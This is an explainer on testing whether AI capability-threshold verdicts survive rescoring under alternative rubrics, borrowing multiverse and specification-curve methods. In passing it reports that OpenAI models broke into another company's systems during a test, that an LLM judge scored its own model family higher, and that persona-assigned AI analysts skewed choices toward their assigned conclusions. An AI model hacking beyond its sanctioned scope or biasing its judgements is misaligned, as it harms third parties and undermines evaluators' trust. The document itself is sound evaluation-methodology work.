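# Rescoring under alternative rubrics to test AI capability-threshold decisions

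## How a rubric turns transcripts into a threshold verdict

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some of these tests produce text that nobody can quickly mark right or wrong, such as a laboratory plan or the log of an attempted intrusion. A person or another model scores the text against a written set of rules called a rubric, and the developer compares the score with a number that indicates danger. Rescoring under alternative rubrics is a proposed check on that result. The evaluator scores the same text again under other rubrics that a competent author might have written, to see whether the conclusion changes. The idea comes from statistics, where multiverse analysis tests whether a result holds under other reasonable ways of analysing the same dataset.

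### Why developers test, and what a finding sets off

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry association, describes these assessments as tests of whether a model could raise the risk of severe harm, for instance through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research that runs without people. Several developers have published policies that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without adequate protection. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which such a policy calls for stronger safeguards.

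Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes the 2023 original as a set of if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. The company activated one set of these safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that block dangerous chemical and biological content. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" is not deployed until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that fell short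 of stricter security controls.

These consequences can change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. California, New York and the European Union have started requiring developers to publish such frameworks, so the thresholds are no longer purely private.

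### One result, followed through the chain

A capability threshold is a sentence in a policy, and no test measures it directly. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the decision and asking who will use the result, which attacker and scenario worry them, which ability would make the critical difference, and at what level that ability becomes dangerous, before working towards the test. For a scored test, this process produces a cut score, the number that the developer takes to represent the capability threshold. Some tests need no rubric to produce a score. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks before release, uses some questions with fixed correct answers and others with open answers, which it grades by rubric.

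Take an invented case of the open kind. A developer asks a model, five separate times, for a written plan for a demanding laboratory procedure. The stored record of each attempt is a transcript. The rubric contains the criteria, their weights, the scale and a description of what earns each level. The judge, who may be an expert or another language model, applies it. Here there are four criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 5: technical accuracy (weight 40), completeness (30), handling of likely failures (20) and clarity (10). The judge gives the first transcript 4, 3, 2 and 5. Each criterion contributes its weight times the fraction of the scale earned, so the total out of 100 is

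40 × 4/5 + 30 × 3/5 + 20 × 2/5 + 10 × 5/5 = 32 + 18 + 8 + 10 = 68.

The other four transcripts score 61, 57, 55 and 49. Combining the five scores into one is called aggregation. The mean is 58 and the best attempt is 68. The verdict is whether the combined score is below the cut score, or at or above it. If the cut score is 60, the same five plans are "below" on the mean and "at or above" on the best attempt. If the verdict is "below", the developer can release the model under its existing protections. If it is "at or above", the developer has to strengthen them.

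In symbols, let x(j,k) be the level that transcript j earns on criterion k, m the top of the scale, w(k) the weight of the criterion and c the cut score. Then

S(j) = Σ w(k) · x(j,k) / m, summed over the criteria k,

T = A(S(1), …, S(n)), where A is the aggregation rule,

and the verdict depends on whether T ≥ c.

The rubric in this example gives partial credit, so a 3 for completeness earns 18 of the 30 points. A stricter author might award all 30 points at level 4 or above and none below it, reasoning that a plan with a missing step does not work. The first transcript's score then falls from 68 to 50. Another author might keep partial credit but add a gate, a rule that caps or zeroes a score when a critical step fails. If a mark below 3 for likely failures caps the total at 50, the first transcript again gets 50. If the other four plans pass the gate, the mean drops to 54.4 and the best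 score is now 61, which still clears the cut score by a point.

Real decisions are less strict than this arithmetic. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on expert assessments as well as test results. A rubric also doesn't have to set a cutoff on the total score. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities in language models, has judges score how well a model resists harmful requests, but leaves the verdict on that resistance to judgement rather than calculating it from the total.

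### Ruling out, ruling in, and uplift

The meaning of a verdict depends on the kind of test behind it. A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a threshold, so it uses a task easier than the real one, where failure is informative. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, so its task must be close enough to the real one that success is informative. The Frontier Model Forum suggests human expert performance as a natural line for ruling out. If a novice using the model performs well below expert level on key technical tasks, those tasks probably remain an obstacle. A high score on the same test is much weaker evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, which removes a strong argument that risks are low but doesn't provide strong evidence that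 they are high.

Many thresholds concern what people can do with a model. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) defines uplift studies as comparisons with a "status quo", such as having the internet. Some evaluators, including the Frontier Model Forum, state uplift as the difference between the results of people with the model and people without it, and others state it as a ratio. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet.

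A cut score set as a ratio and one set as a difference can lead to opposite verdicts. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 1 percent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean about 4.5 percent in the other group, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. Starting from 50 percent, it would mean about 82 percent, a gain of 32 points. The first case would meet a cut score of "three times as many successes" but not one of "twenty points more", and the second case would do the reverse. Both cut scores still depend on the rubric, because somebody must first decide what counts as a feasible protocol. CSIS also mentions a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing multistage work. Rescoring written plans cannot show whether people could complete the experiments they describe.

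### The author's choices, and what developers disclose

Each step of the chain requires a choice, and a complete set of scoring choices, from criteria to cut score, is called a specification. How much of the specification readers can see depends on the model report (or "system card"), the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a 2025 checklist of 28 items that a model report should cover. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, reproduce the checklist and compare three reports with it. The table pairs the scoring choices with the nearest STREAM items.

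| Step | What the author decides | What STREAM asks the report to state |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Which qualities or steps count, and how finely to divide them | How the evaluators created the grading criteria, and their quality control |
| Scale | Number of levels, description of each, partial credit | The scoring method, in general |
| Weights and gates | Relative importance of criteria; which failures cap the score | No separate item |
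| Judge | Expert or language model, and with what instructions | Who or which model graded, by what process, and any check on agreement |
| Aggregation | Mean, best attempt or another rule | Representative statistics such as mean and maximum, with uncertainty and number of runs |
| Cut score | An expert baseline, an uplift figure or a fixed number | Which results would rule the capability in or out |
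| Overall conclusion | How several results combine | What evidence would have overturned the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance |

STREAM also has an item on alternative testing conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, but no item in the checklist covers what the score would have been under another rubric. A developer could therefore satisfy every grading item by describing one rubric well.

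In practice, reports disclose less than that. Reed and colleagues examined the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. Of the 23 items in their summary, at least one report met 16 in part or in full, and no report met the other seven. Although all three developers used the same virology troubleshooting test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no intervals. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark; OpenAI set indicative thresholds beforehand but kept them internal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) likewise lists rule-in and rule-out thresholds among the details available in a system card for a model tested against Anthropic's safety levels. None of the three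 reports stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusion. Readers can therefore generally find a headline score and the answer format, and sometimes a cut score. It is harder to say how often they can find weights or gates, since STREAM does not count these separately.

OpenAI's choice of format for the same virology test hid a gain in ability between o1 and its successor, o3. OpenAI ran the test as multiple choice with one correct answer, and both models scored 59 percent. SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. The second run gave the models a harder task, so it was not a rescoring of stored answers.

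Version 1 of STREAM, the latest when Reed and colleagues wrote in October 2025, covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It leaves out uplift studies and red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model. Both depend heavily on human judgement. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, asks evaluators more generally to document their metrics, datasets and protocols.

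### Three sources of doubt

Suppose the developer in the invented case uses the mean and announces that 58 is below the cut score of 60. One reason to distrust this verdict is that it rests on only five transcripts. Their totals range from 49 to 68, so the 95 percent confidence interval around the mean runs from about 49 to about 67, extending well above and below the cut score. More attempts would narrow the interval.

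Judges are another source of doubt because they disagree even when they use the same rubric. In *FUSE*, five judges scored a sample of 360 items for harmfulness. The main judge's ranking of the models correlated at 0.776 with the ranking from the five-judge average, which is good but imperfect agreement. One judge, the language model GPT-4o-mini, scored outputs from its own model family 7.9 points higher than the alternative judges did on average. Better training for judges or a larger panel can reduce this kind of error.

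Neither remedy addresses the choice of rubric. Even with a thousand transcripts and a panel of judges in perfect agreement, it would be unclear whether clarity deserves 10 points or 25, because every judge applies the same weights. The wording of the levels is also debatable. The harm rubric in *FUSE* assigns 10 points to information at "textbook level" and 15 to "common knowledge", and another competent author might well have reversed them. To study this source of doubt, an evaluator deliberately changes the rubric and rescores the same transcripts, a step known as rubric perturbation. This does not address the other two sources of doubt.

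A model's score can depend heavily on how many rubric criteria a response must meet to count as a detection. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) evaluated eleven models for risky strategic behaviour and by default required a response to meet 30 percent of the criteria. Raising that requirement from 10 to 50 percent lowered the detection rate for Qwen3-235B from 87.4 to 49.7 percent, one of the smaller drops among the models. The order of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.95, so the choice of requirement has little effect on how models compare. But a threshold decision depends on whether one model's score clears a fixed number, and a change of this size can alter the verdict.

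### Close to the cut score

Suppose the cut score is 60 and switching between reasonable rubrics changes a result by at most ten points. A score of 25 then gets the same verdict under all of them, but a score of 58 may not. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that even a significant measurement error is harmless far from a threshold, while close to one a small improvement on a benchmark could correspond to meaningful progress towards danger.

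Leading models are now in the second position for some thresholds. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which capabilities have clearly approached its thresholds but the company remains substantially unsure whether they have passed them. In February 2026 it added, in its record of policy changes, that ruling out that a model had passed its threshold for automated AI research had come to require "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The choice of rubric is likely to matter most when an assessment is subjective and the result is near a cut score.

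It is also where the developer has the most at stake. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the preliminary finding on Astra, and a separate incident in which OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A developer whose result sits just above a cut score therefore has a reason to prefer a rubric that places it just below.

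A developer's incentive to score leniently is not evidence that it did so. OpenAI itself announced the Astra finding, based on preliminary results, and Anthropic says it has applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution in ambiguous cases. The strictest test is not always the best one either. Gekker and colleagues point out that a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to risky decisions, while an overly strict one can restrict useful models and lose credibility before a real danger appears. They want experts to agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, before there are results. But agreeing on a cut score does little to constrain the verdict if the rubric can still change afterwards. In the invented case, the first plan scores 68 with partial credit and 50 without it, so whether it clears an agreed cut score of 60 depends on the rubric.

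## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis applied to a yes-or-no verdict

Psychologists faced the rubric author's problem years earlier when analyzing experiments. A researcher with a finished dataset still has to decide whom to exclude, which outcome to report and what to control for. Each decision can change the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a result with a p-value under 0.05 counts as "significant", so the researcher, like the AI developer, reaches a verdict by comparing a number with a threshold.

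### Degrees of freedom and forking paths

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that researchers have so much freedom in collecting, analysing and reporting data that they can find an effect where there is none. Its simulations, reprinted in PSU Psychology's *Questionable research practices*, covered four "researcher degrees of freedom": choosing among outcome measures, choosing the sample size, adding control variables, and reporting only some experimental conditions. Someone who measures two unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one is statistically significant has a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent chance of a false positive instead of 5 percent. With five outcomes, the chance is about 23 percent.

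Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out that a p-value is misleading even when a researcher runs only one analysis, if different data would have led to a different analysis. They called this the garden of forking paths. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, stress that the phrase describes ordinary research and does not accuse anyone of misconduct. Likewise, a developer can write one rubric in good faith, score the transcripts once, and still reach a verdict that another sensible rubric would have reversed.

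### The first multiverse

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, proposed running all the reasonable analyses and reporting every result. Their example was a published study of 275 women, which had found that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had made five choices about how to prepare the data before testing anything. Steegen et al. listed the options for each: five ways to separate high from low fertility, two ways to estimate the next menstrual period, three ways to classify relationship status, three exclusion rules based on cycle length and two based on how sure the women were of their dates. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, 60 of which were internally inconsistent. Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternatives from other papers by the same research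 group, so it is hard to object that nobody would analyse the data that way.

Seven of the 120 remaining combinations gave a significant result. In a second study, of 502 women, 88 of the 210 combinations did. The authors concluded that the first finding was too fragile to take seriously and that the second was uncertain.

Steegen et al. also examined which choices mattered. In the second study, much depended on how to classify women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner", an answer that could mean either single or in a relationship. Counting them as in a relationship made most of the religiosity results non-significant, while the exclusion rules hardly mattered. A clearer question would have removed that choice and reduced the 120 combinations to 40, which Steegen et al. call deflating the multiverse. Registering one analysis in advance does not have the same effect, because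 the registered choice can be just as arbitrary as any other.

### Specification curves and their joint test

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, turned a similar idea into a three-step procedure. The researcher first lists the reasonable specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. The researcher then draws the curve by plotting all the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks under each point to show which choices produced it. Finally, the researcher runs a joint test of whether the results as a whole are inconsistent with there being no effect. FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis* says the method differs from multiverse analysis in its plot and its use of inferential statistics.

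Their main example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates from one fewer death to twelve more. Nearly all (1,704) had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant. To test the specifications jointly, they shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any real link between name and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications, repeating this 500 times. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the shuffled datasets, so the joint p-value was 425/500 = 0.85, and the real data were consistent with chance. The same test supported the finding of a well-known hiring experiment that employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names, with 85 of 90 specifications significant and a joint p-value below 0.002.

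In the supplement to the journal version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson justify the alternatives one by one. They included a regression on the logarithm of deaths partly because a well-cited paper on disasters had used one. They left out a model designed for data with many zeros because only a tenth of the storms had caused no deaths. An evaluator could give similar reasons for each alternative rubric.

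### Definitions for a threshold verdict

For a capability evaluation, the fixed material is a set of transcripts and the choices are those of the rubric's author. Write a specification as

s = (criteria, weights, scale, gate, judge, aggregation),

together with a cut score c(s). Let S(s) be the combined score that s gives the transcripts, the quantity T in the earlier formula. Then

V(s) = "crossed" if S(s) ≥ c(s), and "below" otherwise.

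Call the developer's own specification s₀, and let N be the number of specifications in the set, including s₀. Three quantities describe the outcome:

- The survival share is the number of specifications with V(s) = V(s₀), divided by N.
- The margin is M(s) = S(s) − c(s), the distance to the cut score. It is negative when the verdict is "below".
- The switch rate of a scoring choice is found by taking all pairs of specifications that differ only in that choice and counting the fraction with opposite verdicts. The decisive choice is the one with the highest switch rate.

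The judge is part of s because changing it can change the verdict, but an evaluator who wants to isolate the rubric's effect should hold the judge fixed and vary the other elements.

The survival share does not show how far a score is from the cut score. If the cut score is 60, a model that scores 59 under every rubric and one that scores 20 both have a survival share of 100 percent. The margin distinguishes them, but it needs an error estimate. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) and *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) both treat a specification as having its own statistical uncertainty, and the latter mainly studies the resulting distributions. In the invented case from earlier, the margin was −2, with a standard error of about 3.2.

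A survival share of 90 percent means that 90 percent of the specifications give the original verdict, not that the verdict has a 90 percent chance of being right. Rohrer and colleagues warn against this "illusion of probability", a term they take from a survey of multiverse reports. Specifications are not equally likely to be correct, and many are near copies of each other. If a set has only two specifications, one for each verdict, the survival share is 50 percent. Adding three slight variations on the original specification that give the same verdict raises the share to 80 percent, though nobody has learned anything new about the model. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications for this reason. Steegen and colleagues set no level at which a result becomes robust.

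The switch rate uses all pairs because choices interact. In the second fertility study, two of the three ways of classifying relationships gave consistently significant results under some definitions of fertility and consistently non-significant ones under another. Changing one choice at a time from the original analysis would miss some of these combinations. There may also be no single decisive choice. Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, re-analysed a study of code reviews that one of them had co-written. Nine decisions gave 3,072 analyses, only six of which reproduced the published result, and each of the nine could flip it. Naming one decisive choice in such a case would falsely suggest that settling it would settle the verdict.

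### Why the joint test does not carry over

The joint test checks for any effect at all, but a threshold decision depends on whether an ability is large enough to matter. The model in the invented case can undoubtedly write part of a laboratory plan, so a test against zero ability would reject under every sensible rubric. That result would not help anyone decide whether the model belongs above or below 60.

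Shuffling is also impossible for most of these evaluations. It worked for hurricanes because any storm could have received any name, but transcripts from a single model have no label that can be shuffled in this way. An uplift study does have one, because the evaluators decide at random who gets the model. They can shuffle that label to test the hypothesis of no uplift. They can also test the hypothesis of a 20-point uplift by first subtracting 20 from every score in the model group, if they assume that the model helps everyone equally. But 20 points under a lenient rubric may not mean the same as 20 points under a strict one.

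In *PIMAX*, a method for testing many specifications together, rejecting the global null hypothesis indicates an effect in at least one specification. If an evaluator replaced "no effect" with "below the cut score", rejection would mean that the model had crossed the cut score under at least one rubric. A cautious evaluator might want that warning, but the test cannot rule the capability out.

To show that the true score is below the cut score under every rubric, the developer has to reject the hypothesis that it is at or above the cut score under at least one. This means testing each rubric separately and rejecting in every test. The developer doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because each added rubric makes the claim harder to establish. The invented case fails on the first rubric, where the mean is only 0.6 standard errors below the cut score.

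The joint test is contested even in ordinary research. Rohrer and colleagues cite doubts about whether its null hypothesis matches what readers take from the result. *Inference with specification curve analysis* reports that the developers of a software package for specification curves held off adding the test because they were unsure when it was appropriate. Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*, studied another way to test a multiverse and found only moderate power unless samples or effects were large. They still regard the multiverse as useful for exploring how results vary, and this descriptive use is the part worth keeping for threshold decisions.

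### A cut score belongs to its rubric

Steegen et al. could count significant results across 120 datasets because 0.05 is meant to have the same meaning in all of them. If there is no effect, a valid p-value falls below 0.05 one time in twenty, whatever the exclusion rule. Rubric points have no such shared meaning, so the cut score of 60, which was chosen for one rubric, may need to change for another.

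Suppose that, in the invented case, the rubric that gives no partial credit for completeness lowers the mean score of the five plans from 58 to 52. The model may be further from danger than it appeared under the original rubric, or the new rubric may be harsher on everyone, including people who could certainly do the work. The evaluator can't tell which from the scores of the five plans, and so needs a rule for c(s). There are three main candidates.

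**Keeping the same number** sets c(s) = 60 for every rubric, and the model is below by 8 points. This assumes that 60 points represent the same level of danger under every rubric. The assumption is reasonable if the number has a concrete meaning, such as "60 percent of the critical steps are correct", and the alternative rubrics still count those steps. It is poor when the alternatives differ in overall severity, because harsh rubrics will then produce "below" and lenient ones "crossed" almost regardless of the model.

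**Re-anchoring to people** means scoring plans by human experts, and perhaps novices, under both rubrics and moving the cut score in line with their scores. Suppose experts average 75 under the original rubric and 66 under the strict one. The original cut score was 80 percent of the expert mean, so the new one is 0.8 × 66 = 52.8, and the model scores 0.8 points below it.

Another evaluator might set the cut score by its relative position between the novice and expert averages. If novices average 30 under the original rubric and 18 under the strict one, the original cut score is two-thirds of the way from novice to expert, since (60 − 30)/(75 − 30) = 2/3. The same position under the strict rubric is 18 + 2/3 × (66 − 18) = 50, so the model crosses the threshold by 2 points. This verdict is the opposite of the previous one, although both calculations use the human baseline.

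Re-anchoring assumes that the capability threshold is defined by performance relative to people, and that the chosen level of relative performance marks the same danger under each rubric. It also assumes that the judge treats human and machine writing alike. A judge that favours its own model family, as one did in *FUSE*, would raise the model's score without raising the baseline. Re-anchoring also requires the original human plans, because an average taken from an old report can't be rescored. A small group of experts adds its own error to the cut score.

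**Equate the two scales.** Testing organisations face a similar problem when they replace one version of an exam with another. Equating puts both versions on a common scale by comparing how they score a shared set of work. In its simplest, linear form,

c(s) = μ(s) + [σ(s)/σ(s₀)] × [c(s₀) − μ(s₀)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a reference set of plans under each rubric. The formula keeps the cut score the same number of standard deviations from the reference mean. If the reference plans have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 under the original rubric, and 42 and 20 under the strict one, the new cut score is 42 + (20/15) × 10 = 55.3. The model is below by 3.3.

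Equating assumes that both rubrics measure the same ability about equally reliably, and that the reference plans are a fair sample of the range that matters. A different reference set can give a different cut score. If few plans score near the cut, the formula relies heavily on a linear relationship that may not hold there.

| Rule | Cut score under the strict rubric | Model's margin (score 52) | Main assumption |
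|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the number | 60 | −8 | 60 points mean the same under both rubrics |
| Re-anchor to 80 percent of the expert mean | 52.8 | −0.8 | Danger lies at a fixed share of expert performance |
| Re-anchor two-thirds of the way from novice to expert | 50 | +2 | Danger lies at a fixed point between novice and expert |
| Equate | 55.3 | −3.3 | Both rubrics measure the same ability, and the reference set is suitable |

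Equating can also make the whole check empty. Suppose the evaluator has no separate reference plans and uses the model's own transcripts, with the mean as the aggregation rule. Then μ(s) is simply S(s), and the formula gives

S(s) − c(s) = [σ(s)/σ(s₀)] × [S(s₀) − c(s₀)].

The ratio of standard deviations is positive, so the margin always keeps its original sign. The survival share is therefore 100 percent for any rubric, even a bad one, as long as it doesn't give every plan the same score. This means the reference set must come from elsewhere.

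A milder version of this problem remains with good reference plans and with human baselines. Both rules remove whatever severity a rubric applies equally to the model and to the comparison group. If the strict rubric merely has a harsher tone, the evaluator wants that severity removed. But its author may have been strict because they believed that a plan with a missing step doesn't work and so isn't dangerous. Equating would then discard part of the disagreement between the rubrics as if it were only a difference in units.

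The wording of the capability threshold should therefore determine which rule to use. If the policy compares the model with experts, re-anchoring is the natural choice, and the evaluator should fix its exact form before seeing the scores. If the policy names a concrete standard, keeping the same numerical cutoff is better, provided the alternative rubrics count the same thing. Equating suits rubrics meant to be interchangeable versions of one test. When the rubrics reflect different views of what makes a plan dangerous, none of the three rules is fully satisfactory. Experts would then have to set a new cut score for each rubric, for instance by choosing plans they consider barely dangerous and checking their scores under each rubric. This takes more work, and the experts may disagree about those plans too.

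### Which alternatives belong in one set

It would be a mistake to treat the rule for moving the cut score as one more choice and pool all the verdicts in a single survival share. As Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) explain in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, a multiverse is informative only if its alternatives are interchangeable. They sort decisions into three types on that basis.

In a Type E decision the alternatives are equivalent for practical purposes. They measure the same thing, about equally well and with similar precision, so they belong in one set. For example, one weighting might give accuracy 40 points and completeness 30, while another gives each 35. The two could qualify if equally competent experts had proposed them and nothing in the threat scenario favoured either.

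In a Type N decision, analysts have good reasons to expect the alternatives to differ, and often to prefer one. For example, if the threshold concerns whether a plan would work, a rubric that gives half its points to clarity of writing is a worse measure than one that gives most of its points to technical accuracy, so the clarity rubric does not belong in the analysis even if it is easy to add.

In Type U (uncertain) decisions, the alternatives may well differ, but nobody knows which is right. One example is whether a rubric should use a gate, which caps the score when a step is missing. If a novice could notice and repair the missing step, capping the score would understate the danger, and if not, leaving it uncapped would overstate the danger. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend exploring such alternatives separately, so the evaluator would report one survival share with the gate and another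 without it. The difference between the two shares also indicates what to find out next, which here is whether novices can repair the step.

They show the harm in mixing the types with simulated data on inflammation and depression, in which the true effect was 0.20. Combining every measure, control variable and exclusion rule gave 1,216 specifications with a median effect of 0.01, and only 27 percent were significant. After vetting each choice, they kept two sets of six specifications, one for each of two theories about the role of fatigue. The six effects under the correct theory were all significant and between 0.14 and 0.16, while those under the wrong theory were all close to zero. The large analysis had obscured a real effect by including many specifications that nobody had good reason to run. In a capability evaluation, a majority of weak rubrics could likewise override the few that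 detect a dangerous ability.

A few bad options are enough to do this. Five choices of two options each give 32 specifications, and if one option is clearly better in every choice, only one of the 32 is fully justified. Dropping criteria at random to create more rubrics is risky for a similar reason. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise a well-known study of teenagers' well-being that built over 15,000 measures from subsets of questionnaire items. They estimate that a single item from one 25-item questionnaire would have a reliability of only about 0.14, compared with about 0.80 for the full questionnaire, on a scale where 1 means no random error.

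Alternatives can also answer different questions. The mean of five attempts describes what a user typically gets, while the best attempt describes what a persistent user who can recognise a good plan might get, so disagreement between them doesn't make either result fragile. Rohrer and colleagues describe a similar dispute in political science, where a critic re-analysed a large multiverse and found that much of the variation came from models that were no longer justified once the research question was clear. The rules for moving the cut score should also be kept separate, because "60 points" and "80 percent of expert performance" are different standards.

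Rohrer and colleagues find these distinctions sensible in theory but doubt that they will settle much in practice. Classifying each decision takes expert knowledge, uncertain cases are likely to be common, and a researcher could call alternatives equivalent because they support the preferred result. They point to two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers and technology. One concluded that any association between technology use and well-being was small, and the other found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media.

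Which alternative rubrics to include depends on the purpose of the analysis. Rohrer and colleagues would allow a critic to include alternatives that answer different questions, as long as the original researchers might plausibly have used them. An outside reviewer of a threshold decision could therefore follow Steegen et al. and draw alternatives from the developer's own earlier rubrics, to see how easily the verdict might have gone the other way. A developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has a harder task, because it must first settle which question the threshold is meant to answer and leave out rubrics that answer another one, even if the company has used them before.

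## Building a set of alternative rubrics: a worked example and its cost

The check starts from a finished evaluation, with its transcripts, rubric and verdict. The evaluator freezes the transcripts, lists the scoring choices, justifies each option and removes combinations that make no sense. The evaluator then rescores the transcripts under each remaining combination, plots the results and looks for the choice that decides the verdict.

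A small invented example shows all seven steps. A model makes ten attempts at a task with four steps, A to D, which must be completed in order. Two attempts complete only A, four complete A and B, three complete A to C, and one completes all four. The developer's rubric gives 25 points for each completed step, and the developer compares the mean score with a cut score of 50. The mean is 57.5, so the model has crossed the threshold.

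### Freezing the transcripts

The set of attempts must stay fixed once rescoring starts, with none added, dropped or rerun. Otherwise, a changed verdict could come from a change in the attempts instead of the new rubric. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several other organisations, recommend putting the transcripts into a structured database first. In their example, a set of hacking challenges, they removed empty and incomplete runs, checked that every model had the same number of attempts at each challenge, and kept a stable local copy of the remaining 1,247 transcripts.

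Deciding which attempts to keep is a scoring choice. Dubois and colleagues read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the model had sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Such an attempt is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the two attempts that end after step A were refusals like these, leaving them out would raise the mean from 57.5 to 65.6. The evaluator should either decide whether to keep such attempts before looking at other rubrics or openly treat the decision as one more scoring choice with two options.

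The frozen set must also include the judge's score on every criterion, because a total score alone can't be reweighted. If the cut score came from human experts, the set should include their plans too, because re-anchoring the cut score requires rescoring them.

### Listing and justifying the options

Options can come from the developer's earlier rubrics, from other developers' rubrics for similar tasks, and from experts who have not seen the scores. It helps if the people proposing options do not all expect the same result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different assigned personas analysed one dataset on immigration and welfare and produced 4,392 specifications that passed a methods review. The estimates still ranged from negative to positive, and agents tended to make choices that favoured the conclusion their persona was assigned to believe, so the review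 did not remove the influence of whoever proposed the options.

In the invented case, three choices vary:

- **Weights.** They are equal (25 points each), late-heavy (10, 20, 30 and 40 for A to D) or early-heavy (40, 30, 20 and 10). An author might favour late-heavy weights because the last steps are the hardest, and early-heavy weights because most novices give up at the start.
- **Gate.** There is none, or an attempt scores zero unless it completes C. The argument for the gate is that nothing produced before C is usable.
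- **Aggregation.** The result is the mean of the ten attempts or the best one.

Each option needs a written reason, preferably checked by someone who did not propose it. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, built a system of AI agents that runs multiverse analyses of published papers. One agent lists the options, and another agent's only job is to grade them. The grader applies Simonsohn and colleagues' three conditions for a reasonable specification and marks each option valid, questionable or invalid before anyone computes an estimate.

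These conditions apply fairly well to rubrics. The clarity-heavy rubric mentioned earlier is ruled out because it doesn't fit the theory. A 100-level scale might not be statistically valid if judges cannot tell neighbouring levels apart. Weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with a cut score of 5 duplicate the late-heavy weights with a cut score of 50, because all the numbers are simply divided by ten.

The evaluator then forms every combination and removes the incompatible ones. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (Liu, Althoff and Heer, 2023) describes this procedure for statistical work. For instance, a rubric that merges steps C and D into one criterion cannot also have a gate on C. In this example, all 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations are compatible. They include early-heavy weights with a gate, which reward the first steps most but cancel that reward if C is missing. This pairing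 is consistent because a rubric's author could believe both that the first steps are the hardest and that they are useless alone.

### Rescoring the ten attempts

Without a gate, the attempts score as follows.

| Steps completed | Number of attempts | Equal weights | Late-heavy | Early-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| A and B | 4 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| A to C | 3 | 75 | 60 | 90 |
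| A to D | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The late-heavy mean is (2 × 10 + 4 × 30 + 3 × 60 + 1 × 100)/10 = 42. The gate sets the first two rows to zero, which lowers the mean to (3 × 60 + 1 × 100)/10 = 28. The next table lists all twelve specifications, two to a row, in ascending order of mean.

| Weights | Gate | Mean (standard error) | Verdict on the mean | Best attempt | Verdict on the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
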